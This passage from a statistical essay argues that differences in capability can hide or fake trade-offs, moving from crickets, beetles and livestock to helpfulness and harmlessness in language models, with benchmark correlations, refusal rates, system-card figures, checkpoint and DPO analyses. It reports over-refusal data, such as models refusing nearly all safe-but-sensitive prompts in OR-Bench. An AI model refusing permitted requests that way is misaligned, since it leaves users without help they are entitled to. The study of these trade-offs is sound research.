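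Measuring acquisition solves the problem only if the measurement is independent of the two traits. *Relative flux trade-offs and optimization of metabolic network functionalities* writes the model as X1 + X2 = Y, which gives

cov(X1, X2) = ½[var(Y) − var(X1) − var(X2)].

This equation is correct whether or not A and B are independent, and it holds for any two numbers and their sum, even unrelated ones. For example, among students with the same combined mark in history and chemistry, those with higher history marks must have lower chemistry marks, even if studying history never lowered anyone's chemistry mark.

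This weakens one of King's most impressive results. Across the eight groups of crickets in the table, the original formula predicted 94% of the variance in the observed covariances. But King defined acquisition as the energy in flight plus the energy in reproduction, so the formula could fail only if the total and the share were too strongly related, or if the conversion from energy to tissue mass was poor. The close fit is good evidence that neither problem was severe, but it is not evidence that flight and reproduction compete. The physiological work King cites on how flying and flightless crickets use nutrients is better evidence of that.

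King also suggests estimating acquisition and allocation with principal component analysis, which replaces two measurements with two new, uncorrelated combinations of them. King interprets the combination in which both measurements count in the same direction as acquisition, and the one in which they count in opposite directions as allocation. In the crickets, these combinations matched the energy estimates well, and allocation accounted for more of the variation. But the method produces one combination of each kind from almost any pair of correlated measurements, so it cannot show that a shared resource exists.

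King's rations and Richardson and Smiseth's carcasses are better measures because the researchers set them without reference to the traits, so the model can fail. If acquisition was masking a trade-off, controlling for it should make the trade-off easier to see. *Proximate Drivers of Migration and Dispersal in Wing-Monomorphic Insects* cites such a success in figs, where the trade-off between producing seeds and producing pollinating wasps appears only after researchers control for differences in the figs' resources.

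The model's prediction failed for the beetles' eggs. Richardson and Smiseth suggest that there may be no trade-off between the number and size of eggs, perhaps because females can feed from the carcass while they produce them. Two more general explanations are that a cost may fall on something they did not measure, such as immunity, or that females may differ in some hidden quality. Unlike the first explanation, these two could be used to defend any supposed trade-off against any result, unless researchers go on to measure the missing trait or quality.

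Livestock should provide some of the best tests, because breeders can record what each animal eats, which is very difficult in the wild. If energy allocation limits the animals, breeds selected for rapid growth or high yields should spend relatively less energy on maintenance. Douhard and colleagues surveyed studies that compared more and less productive breeds and found little support for this. Yet highly productive animals often have poorer health or fertility, even where feed is plentiful. Douhard and colleagues propose that time may be the limit. High-yielding dairy cows spend more of the day eating and less of it lying down, and a hen normally can't lay more than one egg a day. If they are right, the trade-off is real but energy is the wrong total to measure, and a fair test would have to record how the animals spend their time.

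## Comparing different models: general capability as the shared cause

The acquisition-allocation model applies to language models only as an analogy. Biologists can measure what an animal eats, but no one has identified a comparable total that a language model divides between helpfulness and harmlessness. The analogy is still useful because differences in general ability could hide a trade-off when models are compared, just as differences in food do when birds are compared.

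### What the biological terms stand for

In the analogy, acquisition is general capability and its causes, mainly training data and computing power. Training a larger model on better data is like a bird finding a richer territory. Allocation is how developers balance objectives in post-training, such as how much harmlessness data they mix in. When they make a given model more cautious, they are like a bird that shifts food from its eggs to its own upkeep.

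The analogy with biology is weakest in its assumption of a fixed budget. Food that goes into an egg is no longer available to the mother, but helpfulness and harmlessness scores do not add up to a fixed total. Better judgement can improve both, since a model that interprets requests well can refuse to explain how to break into a house and still help someone who has lost their keys. Such a model resembles the water fleas that use their food more efficiently. The closest thing to a fixed budget is probably the mixture of training data, where a larger share for harmlessness means a smaller share for helpfulness. Even then, developers can collect more data, and the larger preference models that Bai and colleagues trained were far less sensitive to the mixture.

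More capability can also make a model more dangerous. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) points out that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents but could do more harm if used maliciously. The biological model has no equivalent, since extra food never makes a bird worse off.

A simpler formula keeps the useful part of the model without the fixed total. Let q be a model's capability and t its tilt towards helpfulness, and suppose that its helpfulness H and harmlessness N are

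H = αq + t and N = βq − kt.

Here α and β are the gains in each score from one more unit of capability. If k is positive, there is a trade-off, because at a fixed capability each extra point of helpfulness costs k points of harmlessness. If q and t are independent, then

cov(H, N) = αβVar(q) − kVar(t).

The first term comes from the shared cause and the second from the trade-off, as in the formula for birds. But α and β depend on the benchmark, and either can be close to zero or negative. The sign of the correlation therefore depends on what the benchmarks measure and on how much the models differ in capability and tilt.

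### Safety benchmarks that follow capability

Ren and colleagues measured how closely safety scores follow capability. They collected the results of 26 chat models on twelve benchmarks of general ability, including tests of mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the twelve results that varied most across models. This sum is a model's capability score. The scores they list range from −7.56, for a Qwen 1.5 model with half a billion parameters, to 4.85, for Mixtral 8x22B.

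This one number captured 70.8% of the variance in the capability results. Ren and colleagues tested how well it predicts safety by ranking the same models on each safety benchmark and correlating that ranking with the capability ranking. They scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer.

| Benchmark | What it rewards | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | +0.82 |
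| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Good answers in conversation, as judged by language models | +0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | +0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | +0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

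The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, so ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench behaved much like additional capability tests. Training compute, which Ren and colleagues could estimate for 21 of the chat models, correlated similarly with ETHICS (0.82) and MT-Bench (0.80). This supports treating compute as a form of acquisition.

Correlations this strong restrict how two benchmarks can relate to each other. If two scores have correlations r₁ and r₂ with capability across the same models, their correlation with each other must lie between

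r₁r₂ − √[(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)] and r₁r₂ + √[(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)].

The correlation between MT-Bench, which is roughly a helpfulness score, and ETHICS can range from +0.30 to almost +1, so it would be positive even if the two scores were perfectly opposed among equally capable models. The correlation between MT-Bench and resistance to sycophancy can range from −0.98 to −0.07, so the two would appear to trade off even if they rose together among equally capable models. Differences in capability can therefore hide a trade-off or create the appearance of one.

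ETHICS is a poor stand-in for harmlessness, however, because it tests whether a model recognises what is wrong rather than how the model behaves. Ren and colleagues noticed that scores on their benchmarks of ethical knowledge followed capability and scores on their benchmarks of behaviour did not, although they warn against relying on such distinctions without measuring. The formula used to score a property can also affect how closely it follows capability. They compared two standard measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, while root mean squared calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20.

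These results are now mostly of historical interest because the models date from 2024 or earlier. A set of models with a narrower or higher range of capability could give quite different correlations. Ren and colleagues were also concerned with "safetywashing", in which developers present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, and were not looking for trade-offs.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a more recent UK AI Security Institute paper by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, analysed a much larger set of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Item response theory, a method from psychological testing, estimates hidden traits from answers to individual questions, accounting for how much each question reveals. Three factors explained most of the variation between models, and the researchers interpret them as refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

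Refusal strictness is close to what the analogy calls allocation, since a stricter model should do better on harmful requests and worse on harmless ones that look suspicious. It appears as a separate factor, which suggests that models differ in how they make this trade-off as well as in general quality. But a factor summarises how existing models differ, and does not show what would happen if a developer made one of them stricter. Capability could also still play a large role, since it could influence any of the three factors. In Ren and colleagues' data, capability strongly predicted truthfulness scores.

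### Slopes between model sizes

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) compares scores on HellaSwag, a reasoning benchmark, with scores on TruthfulQA, a truthfulness benchmark, for 63 base models, which have not been post-trained. Across the eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the two scores were correlated at −0.989. Among models above 7 billion parameters in the Llama, Falcon and OPT families, the correlation was above +0.78.

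For each model family, Amin divided the change in TruthfulQA score by the change in HellaSwag score between consecutive model sizes. In most families this slope was negative among small models and positive among large ones. The size at which the sign changed ranged from 0.12 billion parameters (OPT) to 7 billion (Falcon). Two families trained on carefully selected data, Phi and Qwen3, had no negative slopes. Amin concludes that below a critical size "scaling reasoning *hurts* truthfulness", and that above it scaling helps both.

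The slopes do not support the first part of that conclusion. Both scores changed when the developers trained a larger model, but nobody improved a model's reasoning while keeping its size fixed. If size raises HellaSwag scores and lowers TruthfulQA scores, the slope will be negative even if reasoning has no effect on truthfulness. In the formula, β is negative for small models on this benchmark, but we can't infer k from that. Nor do the positive slopes rule out a trade-off, because increasing size could raise both scores even if improving one lowers the other within each model.

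Base models are also poorly suited to showing differences in allocation, since their developers have not yet balanced the objectives in post-training. Within one family, they differ mainly in acquisition, which in the biological model would produce a correlation of +1. A correlation close to −1 is better explained by larger models learning more of the misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests for. The sign also depends on which models are in the sample. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of +0.70 between TruthfulQA and capability across the 27 base models in their sample.

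The critical size is also uncertain. Amin's estimate for Pythia is 3.5 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 13.4 billion. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion, so the data are compatible with no change of sign in that family. Amin used OLMo's own scores to calibrate the prediction for OLMo, a family from another laboratory. The zero slope at the predicted point is therefore not the independent confirmation that Amin presents it as.

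Dividing both scores by the model's width (the number of values it uses to represent each piece of text) changed the Pythia correlation from −0.989 to +0.963. Amin takes this as a sign that narrow models lack room to express both abilities, but acknowledges that dividing both scores by the same growing number can by itself produce a positive correlation. For example, suppose a small model scores 30 on reasoning and 25 on truthfulness, and a model ten times as wide scores 50 and 22. Reasoning rises and truthfulness falls, but after dividing by relative width, the small model still scores 30 and 25 while the large one scores 5 and 2.2, so both abilities appear to fall.

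Amin's best evidence comes from inside a single model, which avoids the problem of comparing different models. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia, internal representations of reasoning prompts and truthfulness prompts became less similar at the output stage, and a wider output stage made them more similar again. However, this evidence is about similarity between representations, which can increase without either benchmark score changing.

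### Refusals, where the trade-off shows

The pattern is very different for refusals. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from eight families on harmful prompts and on safe prompts that sound harmful. To make the safe prompts, they had a language model write harmful requests and rewrite each one into harmless versions, then kept those that a majority of three other models judged safe. This produced 80,000 safe prompts, from which they selected a hard set of about 1,000. They also kept 600 harmful prompts.

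Models that refused more harmful prompts also refused more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Since refusing a safe prompt is unhelpful, helpfulness and harmlessness are correlated at −0.89 on this measure. The table shows results for some of the models, with safe prompts from the hard set.

| Model | Safe prompts refused | Harmful prompts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 99.8% | 0.0% |
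| Llama 2 70B | 96.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | 57.4% | 5.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 | 12.7% | 37.9% |
| GPT-4 preview, January 2024 | 12.1% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Large | 9.7% | 27.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.0% | 30.0% |

The refusal rates on safe prompts are much higher than ordinary users would see, because the hard set contains only prompts that at least three large models had already refused. Claude 3 Opus refused 91.0% of the hard set but only 9.0% of all 80,000 prompts. This selection does not seem to explain the correlation, because the rank correlation between the two kinds of refusal is still about 0.88 for the 20 models with published results on the full set.

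Refusing takes almost no ability, so even a very weak model can refuse everything, and capability did comparatively little to separate the models. Developers also disagreed widely about how cautious a model should be, so tilt varied a great deal. As a result, the trade-off term in the formula was larger than the capability term. For MT-Bench and ETHICS, the capability term was probably larger, because the models ranged from tiny to very large, both benchmarks depend on knowledge and skill, and developers had little reason to sacrifice one for the other.

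Capability still made some difference to refusals. The January 2024 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 refused almost the same share of safe prompts, but GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted more than five times as many harmful ones. GPT-4 was evidently better at telling safe prompts from harmful ones. The difference between the two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo looks more like a general shift toward accepting prompts, because the later version refused far fewer safe prompts and accepted far more harmful ones.

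As with the oaks, a negative correlation alone would not prove a trade-off. But Cui and colleagues also gave four models a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) telling them to be helpful and safe. All four then refused more harmful prompts and more safe ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate rose by about 35 percentage points on harmful prompts and 55 on safe ones, while Mistral Large's rose by about 20 and 10. The trade-off therefore exists within these models, at least for this way of making them safer, and its size differs between models.

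### Successive models from one developer

Comparing successive models from one company removes some of the differences between developers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a system card, a report on how the model did in tests, with each release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, and the card for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, both give results for harmful requests and for benign requests on sensitive subjects. The tests cover sixteen policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic runs them through its API without a system prompt, and again with the system prompt of its consumer site, claude.ai.

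| Models | Setting | Harmful requests assisted | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 → Opus 5 | API | 2.54% → 3.66% | 0.35% → 0.09% |
| Opus 4.8 → Opus 5 | claude.ai | 1.21% → 1.46% | 0.55% → 0.47% |
| Fable 5 → Fable 5.1 | API | 3.06% → 5.33% | 0.01% → 0% |
| Fable 5 → Fable 5.1 | claude.ai | 0.46% → 0.47% | 0.59% → 0.34% |

Each row compares two models within the same card. Comparisons between cards are unreliable because Anthropic updates its tests. For example, Fable 5 assisted with 1.49% of harmful requests on claude.ai according to the July card and 0.46% according to the September one. That gap is larger than most of the changes between models.

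On the API, both new models refused fewer benign requests and assisted with more harmful ones. Anthropic traces most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 to requests about illegal substances. The model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details, such as how to make an injection safer. This suggests a more specific problem than a general shift toward compliance. Correcting what the model writes after it refuses need not make it refuse more benign requests.

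According to Anthropic's June card for Claude Sonnet 5, the model refused malicious cybersecurity requests to a coding agent much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. On a similar test, Anthropic's small model Haiku improved in both respects. Haiku 4.5 refused 66.6% of harmful coding requests and assisted with 88.7% of permitted ones, while Haiku 5.5, released in October, refused 84.3% and assisted with 98.9% (Anthropic, 2026).

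Haiku 5.5 is a more capable model with different training, so its improvement doesn't show that the trade-off has gone. It shows only that the old pair of scores was not a limit for the new model. Haiku 5.5 still accepted about one in six of the harmful requests, and it would have a limit of its own if making it refuse more of them lowered its other score. Capability doesn't fully explain the improvement, since the more capable Opus 5.5 refused only 81.0% of the harmful requests.

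Very low refusal rates on benign requests can also hide a trade-off. Fable 5.1 refused no benign requests on the API, so making it less cautious could not have improved that score. Models that refuse no benign requests all get the same score on this measure, even if they differ in how many harmful requests they assist with.

The effect of caution also appears when the same model runs with different instructions. With the claude.ai system prompt, Fable 5.1 assisted with 0.47% of harmful requests instead of 5.33%, and refused 0.34% of benign ones instead of none. Both settings used the same underlying model in "thinking" mode, so a difference in capability cannot explain the change. The increase in benign refusals was small compared with the drop in harmful assistance, and a better system prompt might avoid it entirely.

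## Comparing checkpoints of one run, and prompts within one model

Checkpoints from one training run differ mainly in how long the model has trained, so differences in training time can hide a trade-off in the same way as differences in acquisition. Comparing prompts within a single finished model removes that difference too, but some prompts are easier to answer well than others, and this can also hide a trade-off.

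### Levels and changes

Suppose that every interval between two checkpoints adds eight points in total, which helpfulness and harmlessness have to share. The numbers are invented.

| Checkpoint | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Change in helpfulness | Change in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | | |
| 1 | 26 | 22 | +6 | +2 |
| 2 | 28 | 28 | +2 | +6 |
| 3 | 33 | 31 | +5 | +3 |
| 4 | 36 | 36 | +3 | +5 |
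| 5 | 43 | 37 | +7 | +1 |
| 6 | 44 | 44 | +1 | +7 |

Across the seven checkpoints, the two scores have a correlation of +0.96. Their changes from one checkpoint to the next have a correlation of −1, because each extra point gained on one score means one point less gained on the other. Neither score ever falls, so a plot of both would show only improvement.

The length of the run matters a great deal here. Let helpfulness at checkpoint i be αi + x and harmlessness be βi − kx, plus their starting values. Here α and β are the steady gains per checkpoint, and x is a temporary tilt towards helpfulness that costs k points of harmlessness per point. If the tilt is unrelated to time, the covariance of the scores over T checkpoints is

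αβ(T² − 1)/12 − kVar(x).

In the table, α and β are both 4 and k is 1, so the first term is 64 and the second is about 1.3. Doubling the number of checkpoints roughly quadruples the first term and need not affect the second. So over a long enough run, any two scores that both keep improving will be positively correlated, however severe the trade-off between them. Using the changes between consecutive checkpoints instead of the scores removes the steady gains, which are the same in every interval, and leaves a covariance of −k times the variance of the changes in x.

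### When the changes mislead

Gains are rarely steady, however. Developers often make updates smaller as a run goes on, and scores flatten as they approach their maximum. Suppose the first three intervals each add 16 points, split between the two objectives as 10 and 6, 6 and 10, and 8 and 8, while the last three each add 4 points, split 3 and 1, 1 and 3, and 2 and 2. A point that goes to one objective is still unavailable to the other, but their changes now have a correlation of +0.69 because both objectives gained more in the early intervals. The total gain in each interval now plays the role of acquisition.

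The order of the data can also make a trade-off appear where none exists. If a developer alternates between helpfulness data and harmlessness data, and each kind adds four points to its own score without affecting the other, the changes in the two scores have a correlation of −1. To find out whether the harmlessness data reduced helpfulness, the developer would have to repeat the run without it.

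Noise is also a problem, because subtracting one noisy score from another doubles the variance of the error. Independent errors pull the correlation between changes towards zero, but errors in two scores of the same responses are often related. A checkpoint that happens to refuse more prompts in one test will score lower on helpfulness and higher on harmlessness in that test. If both evaluators favour long answers, a checkpoint that happens to give longer answers will score higher on both.

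Entire runs can also differ by chance. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models with several reinforcement learning algorithms. With one of them, REINFORCE, runs with identical settings improved at very different speeds, especially in how concise and clear their answers became. The researchers ran each REINFORCE configuration three times and reported the fastest run. A single published curve may therefore show one objective improving before another partly by chance.

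### Competition late in a run

Some objectives are quicker to learn than others. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, with rewards for correct answers, short answers and clearly laid-out steps. In separate runs that each rewarded only one quality, conciseness peaked at about step 165 and clarity only after step 240. Once an objective stops improving, its remaining changes are mostly noise, so a correlation of changes from the first half of a run may differ greatly from one from the second half.

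Whether two objectives compete can also depend on the model. With Qwen3-8B, one of the new training methods produced answers averaging 650 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 831 for a method with fixed weights, and both averaged 83.6% accuracy. With the same set-up on Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, shortening answers consistently reduced accuracy. The researchers suggest that these models either had little left to gain from post-training or lacked the capacity to learn both objectives.

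Comparing gradients is a more direct way to look for competition between objectives. An objective's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises that objective fastest. The cosine of the angle between two gradients is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the cosine is negative, a small step along one gradient lowers the other objective.

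Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, tracked this cosine while training Qwen3-4B for 100 steps with separate rewards for usefulness and harmlessness. Their method evens out the influence of the two gradients when they agree and removes the opposing parts when they conflict. For comparison, they trained a version that just added the gradients.

| Steps | Cosine, full method | Conflicting updates, full method | Cosine, simple sum | Conflicting updates, simple sum |
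|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–33 | 0.66 | 0% | 0.69 | 0% |
| 34–66 | 0.58 | 0% | 0.62 | 0% |
| 67–100 | 0.27 | 19% | 0.52 | 0% |

Both rewards rose under the full method, even though almost a fifth of the updates in the last third of the run involved a conflict. There were no conflicts in the first two thirds. The simple sum never produced a conflict, but it also made less progress. Over the last 20 steps, its rewards averaged 1.15 for usefulness and 1.74 for harmlessness, compared with 1.52 and 2.01 for the full method.

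One plausible reading is that a model far inside the frontier can improve on both objectives at once, and conflicts appear as it gets closer to the frontier. But the two versions followed different training paths, so something other than this progress may have caused the conflicts. Gradients also describe only the effects of small steps.

The published reward curves could not have shown any of this, because Fang and colleagues averaged them over several runs and then over the five most recent steps. This is a sensible way to make a trend readable, but it smooths away the step-to-step changes.

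### Several responses to one prompt

Almost any competent answer to a question about boiling an egg is both helpful and harmless. It is much easier to give an unhelpful or harmful answer to a question about combining two medicines. Across a set of such prompts, helpfulness and harmlessness will be positively correlated, even if more helpful answers to the same prompt are always less harmless.

With only one response per prompt, an investigator can't separate differences between prompts from differences between responses to the same prompt. Let a response's helpfulness be p + h and its harmlessness q + n, where p and q are the averages for that prompt and h and n are the response's deviations from them. The covariance across single responses is Cov(p, q) + Cov(h, n), and the investigator can estimate only the sum.

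Sampling several responses to each prompt makes it possible to separate variation within prompts from differences between them. The investigator subtracts each prompt's average scores from the scores of its responses. The covariance of what remains estimates Cov(h, n), after a small correction for having estimated the averages. This is the law of total covariance with prompts as the groups. The averages don't fully isolate the differences between prompts. With m responses per prompt, their covariance is Cov(p, q) + Cov(h, n)/m, so with two responses it still includes half of the within-prompt covariance.

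In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) compared GPT-5's scores with reference labels for four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The correlation was 0.47 across all responses but only 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels.

Those figures imply that about 0.41 of the overall 0.47 correlation came from differences between prompts. Even if the scores and labels had been perfectly negatively correlated within every prompt, the overall correlation would still have been about +0.19. In this study, the scores and labels both measured the same general quality, so there was no trade-off to find, but differences between prompts could dominate scores for two competing objectives in the same way.

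Some of the variation between prompts comes from the evaluators. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) examined scores for HelpSteer, a collection of responses that people rated for helpfulness and other qualities. Differences between prompts made up 26% of the variance in the human helpfulness ratings, but 45% to 65% of the variance in the scores from each of the 18 publicly released reward models and AI judges tested.

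One reason is that many reward models learn only from comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Adding ten points to the score of every response to one prompt would not change those comparisons, so training doesn't determine how high a prompt's scores are overall. If two evaluators share these arbitrary levels, their scores will correlate across prompts regardless of the responses. But the levels are not all arbitrary. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted each prompt's typical score and then picked the top 30% of responses across all prompts, people had rated the selected responses as less helpful than those picked with the original scores. This happened with all six of their main reward models.

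Correlations across responses can also be negative. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) scored a source model's responses before training it for either helpfulness or harmlessness. On two datasets, the two reward models ranked only about 26% of response pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance, and the rank correlation between their scores was about −0.65. Lee and colleagues conclude that improving one objective usually worsens the other.

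This may partly reflect the reward models. On the dataset from the project by Bai and colleagues, the harmlessness model rewarded refusals to answer questions such as what the health benefits of yogurt are, while a different harmlessness model penalised the same refusals. But this flaw cannot be the whole explanation, because agreement was just as low on the other dataset, BeaverTails, where the prompts are harmful and refusing is the right response.

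Even a within-prompt correlation cannot show whether there is a trade-off, because the correlation depends on the mix of refusals, reckless answers and careful ones in the sample, as with Plaut's agents.

### When two objectives prefer different responses

A simpler within-prompt measure is the preference-pair conflict rate, the share of response pairs that at least two objectives rank in opposite order. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 53.8% for helpfulness and harmlessness in BeaverTails. Two unrelated objectives would conflict in about half of all pairs, so this suggests weak opposition at most. In HelpSteer, the rate was 11.9% for three objectives and 17.9% for five. The rate cannot fall as objectives are added, because a disagreement between any two of them makes the pair a conflict.

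DPO learns from such pairs, and a short calculation shows why conflicts are a problem. Let z measure how far training has shifted the model towards the first response, relative to the source model. If one objective prefers the first response and has weight w, and the other prefers the second and has weight 1 − w, the simplest combined loss is

−w log σ(z) − (1 − w) log σ(−z),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss is lowest when σ(z) = w. With equal weights that means z = 0, so the pair teaches the model nothing. When both objectives prefer the same response, the loss keeps falling as z grows.

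Li and colleagues tested the effect by training models on equally large datasets in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs were in conflict. Models trained on more conflicting pairs did worse on both objectives. At 90%, models trained with one of the two methods were barely better than the source model. The datasets also differed in content, so the conflict rate may not be the only cause. However, removing conflicts also narrowed the range of balances the models could reach between the two objectives.

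When two responses are each better on a different objective, a third may still be better than both on every objective. Li and colleagues had their models write new responses, kept those that scored above both originals on every objective by the models' own estimates, and trained the models on them. On BeaverTails, this improved helpfulness and harmlessness rewards by an average of 2.1 and 3.0 points over earlier methods, so many of the conflicts had evidently come from the responses available.

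### Predicting which objectives improve together

Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, asked whether either kind of measure can predict the outcome of training. They paired helpfulness with each of seven other objectives. Four came from HelpSteer, which people scored, and three from UltraFeedback, a similar dataset scored by GPT-4.

They took two measurements for each pair before the main training. The first was the correlation between the two objectives' scores across 400 prompts. The source model wrote one response to each prompt, and a reward model called ArmoRM scored each response for both objectives. The second measurement was the conflict rate in the training data.

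They then trained models with multi-objective DPO, which replaces the quantity inside the DPO loss with

z = [βd − (1 − w)m]/w.

Here d is how far training has shifted the model towards the more helpful response in a pair, β is a constant that limits how far the model drifts from the source model, and m is how much better that response is on the second objective, according to a separate reward model. Training increases z. If the more helpful response is also better on the second objective, m is positive and the model has to shift further towards it. If it is worse, m is negative and a smaller shift is enough. A lower weight w gives the second objective more influence.

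Each weight needs its own model, and Tsoi and Dönmez trained five or six for each pair of objectives. For verbosity, they trained one set of models towards longer answers and another towards shorter ones. The table's fourth column gives their count of the models that improved on the source model in both objectives. The last column, from a later check, counts every model whose average scores were higher on both (or lower for verbosity, where the aim was shorter answers).

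| Second objective | Correlation across prompts | Conflict rate | Both improved | Both better with repetition control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (HelpSteer) | +0.98 | 2.7% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Coherence (HelpSteer) | +0.91 | 6.7% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Complexity (HelpSteer) | +0.10 | 20.2% | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Longer answers (HelpSteer) | −0.16 | 22.6% | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Shorter answers (HelpSteer) | +0.16 | 77.4% | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
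| Instruction-following (UltraFeedback) | +0.88 | 16.4% | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Honesty (UltraFeedback) | +0.85 | 18.1% | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Truthfulness (UltraFeedback) | +0.81 | 19.2% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

For HelpSteer, the first results largely fit the predictions. Correctness and helpfulness improved together at every weight. With a weight of 0.1 on helpfulness, helpfulness rose from 0.621 to 0.702 and correctness from 0.636 to 0.706. Raising that weight to 0.8 produced smaller gains in both, so the two showed no sign of competing.

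Within the training pairs, the more helpful response was also the more verbose one 77% of the time, but across prompts, helpfulness and verbosity had a correlation of −0.16. The two figures come from different responses and scorers, so prompts may not be the only reason for the contrast. Still, anyone who had only the correlation would have misjudged how helpfulness and verbosity relate within the pairs.

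The UltraFeedback results contradicted the prediction. All three correlations were above 0.8, but no model improved on both objectives, and every model scored lower than the source model on the second. Since the correlations came from one response per prompt, they could have been high only because some prompts were easier, or because ArmoRM gave some prompts higher scores in general. The conflict rates were a better sign of the trade-off, since they were well above those for correctness and coherence and close to the rate for complexity, where only two models had improved on both objectives.

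Tsoi and Dönmez found another explanation in the responses. The UltraFeedback source model wrote an average of 234 words per response, while the trained models averaged between 599 and 972. At least 88% of the trained models' responses repeated some sequence of four words, compared with 48% for the source model. The researchers generated all the responses by always choosing the most probable next token, which can make a model repeat itself.

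They therefore regenerated the responses from the same trained models, penalising repetition and blocking repeated four-token sequences. UltraFeedback responses became 59% shorter on average, and both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. HelpSteer responses shrank almost as much, but no pair's average scores changed by more than 0.04.

With repetition control, the models trained for instruction-following and honesty beat the source model on both objectives at every weight, although honesty improved by less than 0.02. The apparent conflict therefore came at least partly from how the models generated text. But the correlations still did not predict the results of training. Truthfulness, with a correlation of +0.81, still fell below the source model at every weight, while verbosity, at −0.16, now rose together with helpfulness at all six weights. The last column uses a looser standard than the one before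 it, which explains the apparent change in complexity but not the change in verbosity.

It remains unclear why the UltraFeedback scores rose. Repetition control changed the length, wording and content of the responses at once, and ArmoRM scored both versions. The new responses may have been better, or ArmoRM may just give repetitive text lower scores. Tsoi and Dönmez say that only an independent evaluator could settle this. ArmoRM's training data also included both datasets. The researchers trained only one model for each setting, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

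The results also depended on which data they kept. When they dropped training pairs longer than 512 tokens, they lost about two thirds of the HelpSteer pairs, and correctness and helpfulness improved together only at the three lowest weights. In another test, they trained the second objective's reward model only on conflicting pairs. For instruction-following, this nearly produced a trade-off at low weights, where instruction-following improved slightly and helpfulness stayed the same or got worse. But the conflicts may not have been the cause, because the models also wrote far shorter answers, and the set of conflicting pairs was smaller and different in content.

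Joint improvement over a source model does not rule out a trade-off either, since the source model may have been well inside the frontier. Comparing the trained models with one another is more informative, because they differ only in the weight. With repetition control, raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.1 to 0.6 increased helpfulness from 0.543 to 0.553 and reduced truthfulness from 0.570 to 0.554. These differences are small and come from single runs. The trade-off is much clearer for shorter answers, where the same change in weight raised helpfulness from 0.537 to 0.645 but also raised verbosity from 0.274 to 0.426.

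## Adjusting for capability without an experiment

If differences in capability can hide a trade-off, the obvious remedy is to compare equally capable models. The simplest way is matching, in which an investigator pairs models with the same capability score and checks whether the more harmless model in each pair tends to be less helpful.

Matching quickly runs out of models to compare. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety benchmark, looks for questions that work differently for different developers' models by matching the models on estimated ability. The comparison required at least eight models per developer, and only OpenAI, with 21, and Anthropic, with 11, had enough.

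Partial correlation uses every model. The investigator predicts each score from capability with a straight line, then correlates what the two lines leave unexplained. If the scores have a correlation of r with each other, and of r₁ and r₂ with capability, the partial correlation is

(r − r₁r₂) / √[(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)].

In Ren and colleagues' data, r₁r₂ for MT-Bench and ETHICS is 0.79 × 0.82, or about 0.65. Any smaller correlation between the two benchmarks would become negative after adjusting for capability. For example, a correlation of +0.5 would become −0.42.

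Even without adjusting for capability, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a negative correlation for refusals. Across 134 models, scores on two benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests had correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with scores on one that rewards answering harmless requests. Adjusting for capability might not change these correlations much, because the study's truthfulness factor, which probably rises with capability, had a correlation of only 0.01 with refusal strictness.

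### How accurate the capability measure must be

Any capability score is an imperfect proxy, so adjusting for it removes only part of the masking. The patchy island (a = 10, b = 0.5, Va = 4 and Vb = 0.0025) shows how accurate the proxy must be, because reproduction R and survival S have a covariance of +0.74 there despite an exact trade-off.

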